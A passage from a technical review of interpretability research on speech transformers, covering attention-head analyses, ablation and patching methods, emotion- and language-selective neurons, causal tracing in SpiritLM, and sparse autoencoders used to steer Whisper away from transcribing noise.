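| 7 | [s], [th], [ch], [sh], [f], noise | 3.4 |
| 8 | mixed | 3.7 |

Sperber and colleagues call this a linguistically plausible division of labour, but their entropy figures suggest a much less clear division. Head 1, which they label "sibilants", spreads its correlations as widely as head 8, labelled "unfocused", and only the silence head stands out. They also left out four phones that didn't fit the labels. Three heads attend preferentially to hissing sounds, so removing any one of them might change little.

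*Towards Building ASR Systems for the Next Billion Users* (2021) reports a different kind of selectivity, based on a phone's place in the sequence. The study examined a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 40 languages, mostly from India, and then trained further to transcribe Hindi. For each pair of phones, the researchers added up the attention weights between their frames. A large share of heads attended to the next phone, the previous phone or the nearest silence.

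The evidence consists of plots for a few sentences, without a count of heads or an ablation. Adding up the weights in each segment also favours long segments, so a head that spread its attention evenly across all frames would appear to attend more to a twenty-frame silence than to a four-frame consonant.

### English and Turkish compared

Attending to distant sounds can help a speech model more in some languages than in others. In Turkish, the vowel of a suffix has to match the vowel before it, so "of the stamp" is *pul-un* but "of the hand" is *el-in*. *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences* (Gopinath and Rodriguez, 2024) examined whether this vowel harmony affects attention by comparing English and Turkish versions of TERA, a small self-supervised model with 36 heads in three layers.

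The Turkish model had more vertical heads. But its phoneme relation map showed no special link between vowels, and in both languages each phone attended mainly to the same phone. This doesn't rule out a vowel-harmony head, because the map averages all 12 heads of the last layer and could hide the pattern of a single head.

The average scores also differ between the languages, but recording length could explain much of the difference. English scored 5.56 on globalness and −6.92 on verticality, while Turkish scored 4.49 and −5.85. Attention spread evenly over T frames has an entropy of ln T, so longer recordings raise globalness and lower verticality. Both gaps are about 1.07, which is what global heads would produce if the English recordings were nearly three times as long. The English examples that Gopinath and Rodriguez plot are longer than the Turkish ones.

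When they removed heads by type, diagonal heads again mattered most for classifying phones in both languages. The intact models reached 71 per cent accuracy in English and 50 per cent in Turkish, compared with about 39 and 45 per cent with no attention at all. Without diagonal heads, accuracy fell far below even the no-attention level, so the remaining vertical and global heads did more harm than good on this task, as Yang and colleagues had suspected. Attention added only about five points in Turkish, where noisy phone labels probably limited the scores, so these results are weak evidence about whether Turkish depends more on distant sounds.

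### A grammatical cue in French

The studies so far concern sounds, but *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) looks at grammar. French *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same. To spell the last word of *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"), a speech recogniser has to use the plural article *les*. The researchers collected 1,000 recordings with such a cue, mostly an article before a noun or a pronoun before a verb. They kept only recordings in which every model had transcribed both the cue and the ambiguous word correctly.

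They tested three sizes of Whisper and two large wav2vec 2.0 models trained further to transcribe French. The wav2vec 2.0 models have no decoder, whereas Whisper's decoder can consult the text it has written so far. Mohebbi and colleagues measured the cue's contribution to the ambiguous word in three ways:

- Raw attention is the average weight from the ambiguous word to the cue.
- Attention norm multiplies each weight by the size of the vector it moves.
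- Value zeroing sets the cue's value vectors to zero in one layer and measures how far the ambiguous word's vectors change direction.

In XLSR-53, a wav2vec 2.0 model, value zeroing and attention norm showed that the cue entered the ambiguous word's vectors mainly in the middle layers, notably layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. A probe for singular and plural also improved sharply at layer 10. In Whisper medium's encoder, the cue contributed little more than in an untrained network, apart from a slight rise near the top. The decoder relied heavily on the cue, but took it from the written article. Raw attention weights were nearly uniform and showed little of this.

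Removing the cue by silencing the article in the audio sharply reduced the wav2vec 2.0 models' confidence in the correct spelling. Whisper's confidence hardly changed until the written article was hidden from its decoder. So Whisper handled this agreement largely as a text model would, using the words already in its transcript. It still needs the audio to transcribe *les* in the first place, but the experiment skipped that step by leaving the correct text in place.

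Some of the recordings may contain a second cue. French speakers pronounce a [z] between the two words of *ils ignorent* ("they don't know"), but not in the singular *il ignore*. The [z] occurs only before a vowel sound, and it doesn't explain why hiding written text affects Whisper. The experiment is therefore good evidence that speech recognisers use a grammatical cue from another word. Mohebbi and colleagues pooled all the heads in each layer, so the experiment can't show which heads carry the cue, and it could be one head or all of them.

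I found no study from 2025 or 2026 that ties a syntactic relation in speech to an individual head. In text models, some heads do seem to follow such relations. Boleda shows a head in BERT, Google's text model, that attends from "its" to "plant", the noun it belongs with.

### Why a pattern does not show a function

Even a clear attention pattern shows only part of what a head does. The weights determine which frames the head reads, but its output also depends on the value vectors, which determine what it moves from those frames. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a frame whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to another whose value vector has length 5. The first contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.5, so the frame with a ninth of the attention contributes over five times as much.

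This happens in real text models, particularly with frequent and uninformative words, according to work that Mohebbi and colleagues review. They also cite a study of a speech recogniser in which different heads mostly attended to the same frames but had very different value vectors. Heads with similar attention plots can therefore pass on different information.

The source frame is also ambiguous, because after a few layers its vector contains information from other frames. A head that attends to an [s] frame in layer 10 may be collecting information about the previous word. Information can also bypass the head, since another head may copy the cue directly or an earlier layer may already have moved it to the frame where it is used.

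Researchers first argued about these problems in text models. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how early studies plotted attention and treated heavily weighted words as the reasons for a model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith (2019) found that attention agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. Removing a heavily weighted word often changed little, while removing a low-weighted one sometimes caused a serious failure.

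Wiegreffe and Pinter answered, also in 2019, by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which match what the model does. A plot can show only that an explanation is plausible. Testing whether it is faithful requires changing the model and observing the result, so researchers turned to removing heads. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues did this for BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed very little.

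The phone labels that Sperber and colleagues gave their heads are plausible in this sense, but nobody has tested whether they are faithful. Yang and colleagues did remove heads, and found that a head's globalness score was a better guide to whether it could be safely removed than its largest attention weight. When they ranked heads by weight, they removed some whose attention was diffuse and avoided silence, and these heads mattered for recognising speakers.

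In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 small, a text model. Earlier work had found that these heads attend from verbs to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen gave the model phrases such as "The flower by the bed is" and compared the probabilities of "blooming", which suits the flower, and "made", which suits the bed. They then forced the four heads to attend only to "bed" when processing the verb.

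They scored the result on a scale from 0, where the model behaves as if the bed were the only noun, to 1, where it behaves as if the flower were. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. The same manipulation on four random heads had a larger effect in 12 per cent of simulated comparisons, which is too many to show that the subject heads were special. On a second measure, which covers all possible next words, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5 per cent.

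Timkey and Linzen suggest that the subject's identity may also be available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads mattered more at an earlier stage of training. Their test covers 48 sentences of one type in one small model, so the result may not apply to syntactic heads in general. But it shows that heads can follow a grammatical relation closely without controlling how the model handles it.

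Models also differ in how concentrated a function is in particular heads. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used activation patching to find heads that affect which language's sentence structure a text model follows when translating. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single head had most of the influence. In mGPT, the two strongest heads had only about 1.4 and 1.3 times the average head's effect.

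For some heads, the attention pattern predicts the function well. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. When *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all such heads from two small text models, the models' predictions of artificial sequences fell to chance. A third, larger model did much worse than before but stayed above chance, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect.

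*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi et al., 2026) reports a similar result for SpiritLM, a speech model that can learn to read text aloud from a single example in its input. Removing the strongest induction heads eliminated this ability. SpiritLM's developers trained it from Llama 2, a text model, on a mixture of text and HuBERT speech units, so it may have acquired these heads from text. Induction heads also copy sequences in general, so the finding gives no reason to expect a head for plurals or subjects in a model trained on audio alone.

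## Switching neurons and heads off

Firing counts, classifier weights and attention plots suggest which units might matter. To find out whether a model uses those units, an experimenter has to change them while the model runs and observe the output. Experimenters can do this in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same unit.

### Four ways to change a unit

Suppose a neuron in a speech recogniser has the value 5 at a plural noun and 3 at a singular one. A value above 4 pushes the next layer towards a plural spelling, and a value below 4 towards a singular one. The table shows what each intervention does to this neuron.

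| Intervention | Value at a plural noun | Value at a singular noun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 4 |
| Patching from the other noun | 3 | 5 |
| Amplification by 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

Zero ablation always pushes the model towards the singular. The model then gets plurals wrong and singulars right, which makes the neuron look like a "plural neuron", even though its value indicates singulars as reliably as plurals. Mean ablation removes the difference without favouring either answer, so the model has to rely on other evidence. Amplifying the neuron pushes the model towards the plural for both nouns.

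Patching makes the most specific prediction, which is that the spelling should switch. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, write it as

ã = (1 − α)a + αa_ref,

where a is the unit's own value, a_ref is its value on a reference recording, and α sets the mixture. With α = 1 the reference value replaces the original completely.

What one can learn depends on the choice of reference. If the two recordings differ only in grammatical number, a switched spelling shows that the unit carries information about number. If the reference is white noise, the recordings differ in every respect, so a changed output shows that the unit carried information the model was using, but not which information.

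### Double dissociation

Suppose researchers have one list of neurons for the sound [m] and another for plurals. They switch off the neurons on each list in turn and measure how many percentage points the error rate rises.

| Neurons removed | Errors on [m] | Errors on plurals |
|---|---|---|
| [m] list | +20 | +1 |
| Plural list | +2 | +15 |

The first row alone is weak evidence, because recognising [m] might be the more fragile skill, so that any damage of this size impairs it and spares plurals. The second row rules that out, because removing other neurons impairs plurals and spares [m]. Neuropsychologists, who look for this pattern in patients with different brain injuries, call it a double dissociation. Erasing gender neurons in MelHuBERT produced this kind of pattern for male and female speakers.

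### What to compare with

A drop in performance after removing units means little without knowing how much removing other units would hurt. Researchers usually compare it with the drops from removing random sets of the same size. If the chosen set were no more important than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing more damage than each of 19 random sets.

The random sets should also come from the same layers as the chosen set, since damage in an early layer affects everything after it. Their typical values should be similar too, because setting a neuron to zero changes almost nothing if its value is already near zero.

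Removing units with the same apparent preference from other layers tests whether the location matters, and measuring performance on an unrelated task tests whether the damage is specific. If removing the neurons on the plural list also doubles the errors in identifying speakers, the list probably contains neurons that many tasks depend on.

### When other units make up the loss

Ablation can also miss a unit that matters. The simplest case is when another unit does the same thing, like the two [s] neurons in the invented layer at the start, where either one was enough.

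A later unit can also hide the loss. Suppose neuron P adds 4 to the evidence for a plural, and neuron Q, two layers later, adds whatever brings the total to 5. Normally Q adds 1. Without P, Q adds 5 and the total stays the same, so P appears useless although it normally supplies four-fifths of the evidence. An experimenter can reveal P's contribution by removing P while holding Q at 1, which makes the total fall to 1.

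Rescaling has a similar effect. Transformers scale each vector to a standard size before many of their steps. For example, scaling the vector (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If the first component is set to zero before scaling, the result is (0, 1). The second component is now a quarter larger, even though the unit that produced it has not changed.

Removing one unit can have a small effect even if that unit plays a large role, and this can happen without retraining the network. Removing units in groups helps only if the experimenter knows which ones belong together.

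### Damage from abnormal values

Conversely, a model's failure after a unit is removed does not prove that the unit handled the task. Suppose a neuron's output stays between 9 and 11 whatever the speaker says. It carries almost no information about the speech, but later layers were trained with a value of about 10 always present. Setting it to zero gives those layers an input that never occurred in training, and their output may be nonsense.

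Mean ablation would set this neuron to 10 and do little harm. If zero ablation damages a model and mean ablation doesn't, the abnormal value is the more likely cause. But setting several neurons to their separate averages can still produce a combination that never occurs in normal use, such as half the usual signal for a man's voice together with half the signal for a woman's.

### One head and Whisper's repetitions

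Whisper sometimes gets stuck in a loop, repeating the same words. If a speaker says "hey" ten times, the transcript may contain the word hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues looked for the cause in the decoder of Whisper large-v3, using 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to trigger these loops.

Each of the decoder's 32 layers has three parts: self-attention over the text written so far, cross-attention over the encoder's audio frames, and then a feed-forward step. Glazer and colleagues changed one part at a time, setting its output to zero or replacing it with activations from a clean recording that caused no repetition.

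Only cross-attention made a measurable difference. Patching it in layer 23 resolved 76 per cent of cases, and layer 18 accounted for a further 13 per cent. Within layer 18, intervening on head 13 alone suppressed repetition by 78.1 per cent. The paper describes this as one head out of 640 (32 layers with 20 heads each), but that total includes only one of the decoder's two kinds of attention.

The percentages aren't directly comparable. No whole number of recordings out of 102 gives 78.1 per cent, so the figure for the head must refer to a subset of them or to the amount of repeated text. If it is even roughly the share of recordings that intervening on the head can fix, then interventions in layers 18 and 23 largely fix the same recordings. That would make sense if both layers are steps in the process that produces the loop, since layer 18's output feeds into layer 23 and disrupting any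 step would stop it. A head can therefore be necessary for a behaviour without being the only place that produces it.

The scan of layers is a useful partial control, because the same change in other layers did much less. But the account of the experiment gives no error rates for the repaired transcripts or for ordinary recordings. Glazer and colleagues suggest that engineers could act on these components without degrading core performance. Checking this would require those error rates, because a head that helps the decoder keep its place in the audio may well matter for normal transcription.

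Their explanation is that the decoder loses its place. In a repetitive sequence they plotted, the output of cross-attention in layer 18 was strong at first and then declined, while self-attention stayed unusually active. Patching from a clean recording would restore a strong signal. Zero ablation would remove whatever signal from the audio was left, so if they are right, it should make the problem worse. Reporting the two interventions on head 13 separately would therefore be a good test of the explanation.

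A second experiment in the same study dealt more directly with language. The team synthesised 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a more plausible one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the plausible word in 153 of them. Patching in activations from white noise restored the spoken word in 136 of those 153. Patching the encoder worked in 130 cases and patching the decoder in 126, so at least 120 errors could be corrected through either one.

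This is evidence that the encoder also contributes to expectations about words, but only weak evidence that any particular component does, because the team tried many components on each sentence and a single success seems to have been enough. Noise that weakens the influence of context should also cause new errors where context was helping. Patching the same components on sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly would show how often that happens.

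### Emotion-sensitive neurons

Zhao and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on three audio language models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. The models had to choose the speaker's emotion from five options. The neurons they tested are in the feed-forward layers of the decoder that produces text. In these layers, one stream of values, the gate, multiplies another, so setting a neuron's gate to zero makes its output zero.

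For each emotion, four rules selected 0.5 per cent of the decoder's neurons: highest firing rate, lowest entropy, greatest distance from the neuron's average rate (in either direction) and largest gap between its two highest rates.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over three collections of recordings. The first figure in each cell is for the emotion whose neurons were silenced, and the second is the average for the other emotions.

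| Rule | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest firing rate | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Lowest entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Furthest from average | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Largest gap | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |
| Random neurons | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The last two rules produce a dissociation in every model. The full results for the five emotions form a five-by-five table, with the large losses mainly on the diagonal. The random figures are averages over only five sets, too few for a comparison by rank alone to show much, but the gap between 0 and 13 points is far too large to be due to an unlucky draw.

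The first rule shows how misleading a random comparison can be. Before any intervention, Audio Flamingo 3 was right about 54 per cent of the time on average. Silencing the most active neurons lowered its accuracy by about 35 points for every emotion, to near the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Silencing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. Matching the number of neurons is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, because setting a neuron to zero is a much bigger change if it is usually active. The random sets were also not matched by layer, although Zhao and colleagues report that doing so made little difference in pilot checks.

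The dissociation could arise because the neurons represent anger in the voice, or because they make the model more likely to answer "anger". In the second case, silencing them would also hurt recognition of angry clips, and it would slightly improve accuracy on the other emotions by removing some wrong answers of "anger". Accuracy on the other emotions did rise slightly under the last rule. The selection method can't distinguish the two explanations because it used only clips that the model had classified correctly, where the speaker's emotion and the model's answer always match. The researchers shuffled the option numbers, so a preference for a particular number can't be the cause.

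Amplifying the neurons had a smaller effect than silencing them. Under the last two rules, it raised accuracy on the matching emotion by 2 to 3 points and lowered accuracy on the others by less than 1 point. This method requires knowing in advance which emotion to amplify. When Zhao and colleagues amplified the neurons for all emotions at once, accuracy on one collection rose from 59.5 to 61.6 per cent in Audio Flamingo 3 but fell from 64.6 to 60.7 per cent in Kimi-Audio. Amplification did not reliably improve emotion recognition, which fits the idea that many of these neurons push the model towards a particular answer.

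Switching off more neurons strengthened the effect on the chosen emotion but also did more damage to the others. The neurons were mostly in the first layer, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22. Many of them still affected the same emotion in a different set of recordings, although the neurons for "neutral" transferred poorly. These neurons are a moderately specialised group rather than a single "anger neuron".

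Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) followed up with a study of speech output, *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*. They selected neurons using cases where a model had produced the intended emotion and kept the words intact. Intervening on these neurons shifted the emotion of the generated speech, including for speakers not used in the selection. Because the model generates speech rather than choosing a label, a preference for the word "anger" can't fully explain the result.

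### The language that goes in and the language that comes out

A model that transcribes and translates has to handle two kinds of language identity. In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) tried to separate them in SeamlessM4T, a translation model that uses the same text decoder for spoken and written input.

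They selected "language-representation" neurons while the model translated five languages into English, so that only the input language varied. They selected "language-control" neurons during transcription, where the output language varies too. A "neuron" here is any coordinate in the attention, feed-forward, convolution or normalisation parts. For each language, they ranked neurons by how well their average activity over the first *t* output positions identified that language.

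Nakai and colleagues tested the control neurons by fixing the 1,000 highest-ranked and the 1,000 lowest-ranked for a target language, each at a median value from its recorded activity instead of at zero. They then measured how much of the output was in the target language's script. The table gives the percentages for two of the eight language pairs. "Copying" means repeating a written sentence, without audio.

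| Task and change | t = 1 | t = 6 | t = 11 | Random neurons, t = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing German, towards Chinese | 0.0 | 75.0 | 85.8 | 0.0 |
| Copying German, towards Chinese | 0.0 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Transcribing Chinese, towards German | 0.6 | 91.7 | 95.6 | 0.5 |
| Copying Chinese, towards German | 1.9 | 50.5 | 59.0 | 1.8 |

Neurons chosen at the first position, before the decoder has written anything, had practically no effect, although they distinguish the languages well enough to rank highly. Neurons chosen later may partly track the language of the text so far, and fixing their values could make the decoder continue as though it had been writing Chinese. These later neurons affect copying, so at least some of the control doesn't depend on audio.

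The method worked less well in Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model that has no separate text decoder of this kind. About 26 per cent of its German transcripts changed to Chinese script at *t* = 11. In the other direction, 7.5 per cent of the output was in Latin script with the chosen neurons, compared with 10.1 per cent with random neurons.

An output can be in the target script and still be a poor sentence, so Nakai and colleagues read 100 SeamlessM4T outputs by hand, about ten per condition. For transcription at *t* = 11, 84 per cent of the tokens were in the target language and related to the right meaning. But half the outputs collapsed into repetition, compared with a tenth when they changed random neurons. The intervention evidently sometimes forces the decoder into abnormal states.

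In one surviving sentence, the model replaced almost all the German words with Chinese ones but left the verb for "hear" at the end, where German puts it. Chinese would put it earlier, after the auxiliary. Other outputs mixed the two languages or contained malformed words, such as "Taar" for the German *Turm* ("tower"). Nakai and colleagues conclude that the neurons influence word choice much more than syntax. These are only examples, but they suggest that a set of 2,000 neurons can change a sentence's language without controlling its structure.

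The two names also imply more than the experiment tested, because Nakai and colleagues intervened only on the control neurons. A double dissociation would require changing the representation neurons as well and finding that this harms comprehension of the input language without changing the output language.

### Do different rules find the same neurons?

Zhao and colleagues' two successful rules have similar effects, but the study doesn't report how many neurons both rules select. The rules could easily select different ones. Here are four invented neurons, with their firing rates for anger, frustration and three other emotions.

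| Neuron | Anger | Frustration | Each other emotion | Entropy | Distance from average, for anger | Gap, for anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.48 | 0.28 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The firing-rate rule ranks A first, although A doesn't distinguish the emotions at all. The entropy rule ranks B first, the distance-from-average rule ranks B and C equally, and the gap rule picks D. Neuron C stops firing for anger, so setting it to zero would hardly change its response to an angry clip. Switching off the neurons on two lists can therefore have similar effects if both lists include enough neurons like D, even when their other neurons differ. In text models, too, Fan and colleagues found only modest overlap between lists from different methods.

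Even a single rule can select different neurons for speech and text. Nakai and colleagues listed the top 1,000 representation neurons for each language, once with speech input and once with text. In SeamlessM4T, only 5 to 7 per cent of the neurons found with one kind of input also appeared on any language's list for the other. Random sets from the same parts of the network shared about 14 per cent, so the overlap was below chance. In Qwen2-Audio, the speech and text lists shared 45 to 47 per cent, and every shared neuron was linked to the same language with both inputs. The selected neurons in SeamlessM4T's decoder shifted from self-attention at the first position to cross-attention by the eleventh, while those in Qwen2-Audio stayed in the late feed-forward layers.

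Anyone who claims to have found "the German neurons" of a model therefore needs to specify the selection rule, the kind of input and the point in the output. A successful intervention shows that the list contains enough of the right neurons, but not that it includes all of them or excludes all others.

### Tracing a fact from text and from speech

The interventions so far damage or redirect a model. Causal tracing instead damages the input and then repairs one component at a time. In *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*, Modica and Landin (2025) applied it to SpiritLM with prompts such as "Windows Media Player is developed by". Each prompt goes through the model three times:

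1. In the clean run, the model receives the intact prompt, and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise disturbs the vectors for the subject, "Windows Media Player".
3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but one component gets its clean activation back.

The total effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus that in the corrupted run. The indirect effect is the probability in the restored run minus that in the corrupted run. If "Microsoft" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run, the total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.25, so restoring the component recovers half of the loss.

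Modica and Landin synthesised the spoken prompts and used an alignment program to find which speech tokens belonged to the subject. SpiritLM completed 73.86 per cent of the written prompts correctly but only 11 per cent of the spoken ones. The total effects differed as much between written and spoken prompts.

| Prompts | Average total effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Written, in the original Llama 2 | 51.0 |
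| Written, in SpiritLM | 49.0 |
| Spoken, same 754 prompts | 1.9 |
| Spoken, 70 prompts answered correctly from speech | 16.9 |

The figure of 1.9 is weak evidence about where the model stores facts. Over the full set of spoken prompts, the average probability of the right answer was only 1.76 per cent even without noise, so adding noise could hardly lower it. The 70 prompts that the model could answer give a fairer comparison, but the sample is small.

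With written prompts, SpiritLM behaved much like the text model it came from. Restoring feed-forward layers in the middle of the network helped most at the last token of the subject, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Spoken prompts produced the same pattern, but it was weaker and more diffuse. Modica and Landin conclude that speech triggers the same fact-recalling mechanism as text, but less effectively, and they see no sign of a separate mechanism for speech.

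That is plausible, but a weak signal in roughly the same place could also hide differences. The spoken prompts averaged 63 tokens and the written ones 10, so a subject's name was spread over many more positions in speech, and restoring one position at a time may recover only a small part of it. They also restored feed-forward and attention layers in groups of five, which can locate a region of the network but not a neuron or a head. They chose the noise level to avoid abnormal activations, but still list noise as a possible cause of the weak effects in speech, along with alignment errors and the limits of speech tokens.

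### Applying these methods to grammar

These experiments target repetition failures, emotion, language identity and facts. None tests whether a unit carries agreement, tense or negation. The "white lice" experiment concerns expectations about words, and the misplaced Chinese verb is a side effect of an intervention on something else. Mohebbi and colleagues did intervene on a grammatical cue, the French article, but in whole layers.

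Their French recordings could also be used to test single heads. An experimenter would record *Elle a perdu le livre* and *Elle a perdu les livres*, which differ in sound only at the article, and run both through a wav2vec 2.0 model trained to transcribe French. Patching one head's output from the singular recording into the plural one should remove the final "s" from *livres* if that head passes grammatical number from the article to the noun. Patching the same head between two plural recordings should not change the transcript, and neither should patching random heads from the same layer.

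The recordings have to line up frame by frame, because a misalignment of even a few frames would put the wrong sound into the noun. If patching one head at a time never changes the spelling, the experimenter still has to patch heads in groups before ruling out specialisation, since two heads may carry the same cue.

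## Sparse autoencoders: features that span many neurons

All the tests so far examine neurons or attention heads. If a property is represented by a combination of neurons, testing them one at a time will miss it. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose the units in advance. They record a model's activations, without any labels, and train a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. They call each pattern a sparse feature, or feature.

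### Encoding, sparsity and reconstruction

An activation h is a list of *d* numbers. An encoder turns it into a longer list z with one number per feature, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

With ReLU as σ, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input, because z is longer than h. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of z. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this version, called TopK, and writes the reconstruction as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Each column is one feature's pattern, and the matching row of W_enc determines what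 activates that feature.

The invented four-neuron layer from earlier needs only three features.

| Feature | What activates it | What it adds to neurons 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| [s] | half of neuron 1 plus half of neuron 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Loudness | neuron 4 | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Vowel | neuron 3 minus neuron 4 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

A loud vowel, (0, 0, 2, 1), is the sum of the loudness and vowel patterns, and no frame needs more than two features. The [s] feature spans both neurons that looked useless when removed one at a time.

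The vowel feature adds only to neuron 3, but loud consonants also activate that neuron, so it is not a vowel neuron. One therefore has to check both the row and the column. If the layer had a fifth neuron that responded only to [m], the [m] feature would read from and add to that neuron alone. The method can find either specialised or distributed codes, and the weights show which kind it has found.

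### Features in HuBERT and Whisper

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on all 12 encoder layers of HuBERT base and Whisper small. Each autoencoder represents a vector of 768 numbers with 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active in a typical frame. They trained on just under 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40 per cent speech, 45 per cent music and 15 per cent other sounds.

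To test whether the features depend on the random starting weights, they trained a second set of autoencoders on HuBERT. They counted a feature as recurring if it overlapped in time with some feature in the other autoencoder, meaning that both were active in more than half of the frames where either was active.

| Recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
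| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Everyday sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

According to the paper's summary, over 50 per cent of features are consistent, but on speech this holds in only two of the five reported layers, 10 and 12. The matches are not accidental, since two unrelated features that are each active in 0.8 per cent of frames would overlap by only about 0.4 per cent. Features that never fire can't match anything, so the share of consistent features may be higher among those that do. For Whisper, the published tables compare each autoencoder only with an earlier stage of its own training, which is a much easier test.

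Few features recur across the two models. In the last layer, only 180 of HuBERT's features had a match in Whisper.

Some features respond to laughter, sighs, sneezes or whispering, and two in HuBERT's eleventh layer mark the beginning and end of speech. The features are imperfect detectors, and even the best one for whispering had an F1 score of only 0.6. A detector would get that score if it found 60 per cent of the whispered recordings and 60 per cent of its detections were right.

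For phones, Aparin and colleagues labelled a feature with a phone if that phone filled more than half of the feature's active frames. They counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. Whisper scored 92 per cent and HuBERT 89 per cent, but this way of scoring is very lenient. If 50 active features carried random labels from a set of 39 phones, at least one would match in 1 − (38/39)⁵⁰ ≈ 73 per cent of frames. The true chance level is probably lower, because the researchers applied a threshold to decide which features were active.

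Automatic labelling works poorly for speech features. When Aparin and colleagues had a captioning program describe a feature for the sound "ba", it produced "a man is speaking". *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a feature's label predicts when the feature will be active on new data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, labels for text features scored 0.92 and labels for audio features only 0.65.

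### Erasing a vowel

To find out how many features encode one vowel, Aparin and colleagues used recordings of five people saying the names of letters. They ranked the features in HuBERT's last layer by how well each one separated a given vowel letter from the others. Then they removed features in that order, training a new classifier after each removal.

The classifier could barely recognise "A" after 1,152 features, or 19 per cent of the total, were removed. It still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27 per cent were removed. Aparin and colleagues take this as evidence that the features partly separate the vowels, though the two percentages are fairly close.

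The reverse experiment, in layer 9, started with no features and added the best ones first. One or two features were enough to tell a vowel from the others with high accuracy. Because vowels can also still be identified after a thousand features are removed, the information is stored redundantly, like speaker gender in the networks that Chowdhury and colleagues studied. One or two of HuBERT's raw coordinates did just as well, so the autoencoder was not needed to find a compact detector.

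These numbers are uncertain. The count of 1,152 comes from a classifier with no penalty on large weights. With a standard L2 penalty, 160 to 400 removals were enough, fewer than the same classifier needed with HuBERT's raw coordinates. Aparin and colleagues trust the unpenalised classifier more because it can use any information that remains, but they acknowledge that it had more inputs than training examples and was numerically unstable. The letter names are also not single phones, since "A", "I" and "O" are diphthongs in most accents and "U" begins with a consonant. The removals changed only the classifier's input, so they don't show what HuBERT itself relies on.

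More complex properties were spread across more features. Nearly full accuracy took 10 to 150 features when distinguishing two classes, such as men's and women's voices, and 500 to 3,000 for five accents or five emotions.

### Steering Whisper away from false transcriptions

Whisper sometimes outputs fluent sentences for recordings that contain only noise. It also estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech. Aparin and colleagues counted a false alarm when this estimate was below 0.5 for a recording without speech. They trained a classifier to predict false alarms from the features and kept the 100 features with the largest weights. While Whisper small ran, they shifted each of these features by α, down if it predicted a false alarm and up otherwise, and passed the autoencoder's output to the rest of the network.

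| Change to Whisper | False alarms, MUSAN noise | False alarms, everyday sounds | False alarms, WHAM noise | Word error rate, English speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 27% | 51% | 5.1% |
| Autoencoder inserted, no steering | 31% | 24% | 36% | 5.2% |
| Raw activations steered | 20% | 15% | 32% | 5.3% |
| 100 features steered, α = 1 | 12% | 9% | 14% | 5.5% |
| 100 features steered, α = 3 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 98.4% |

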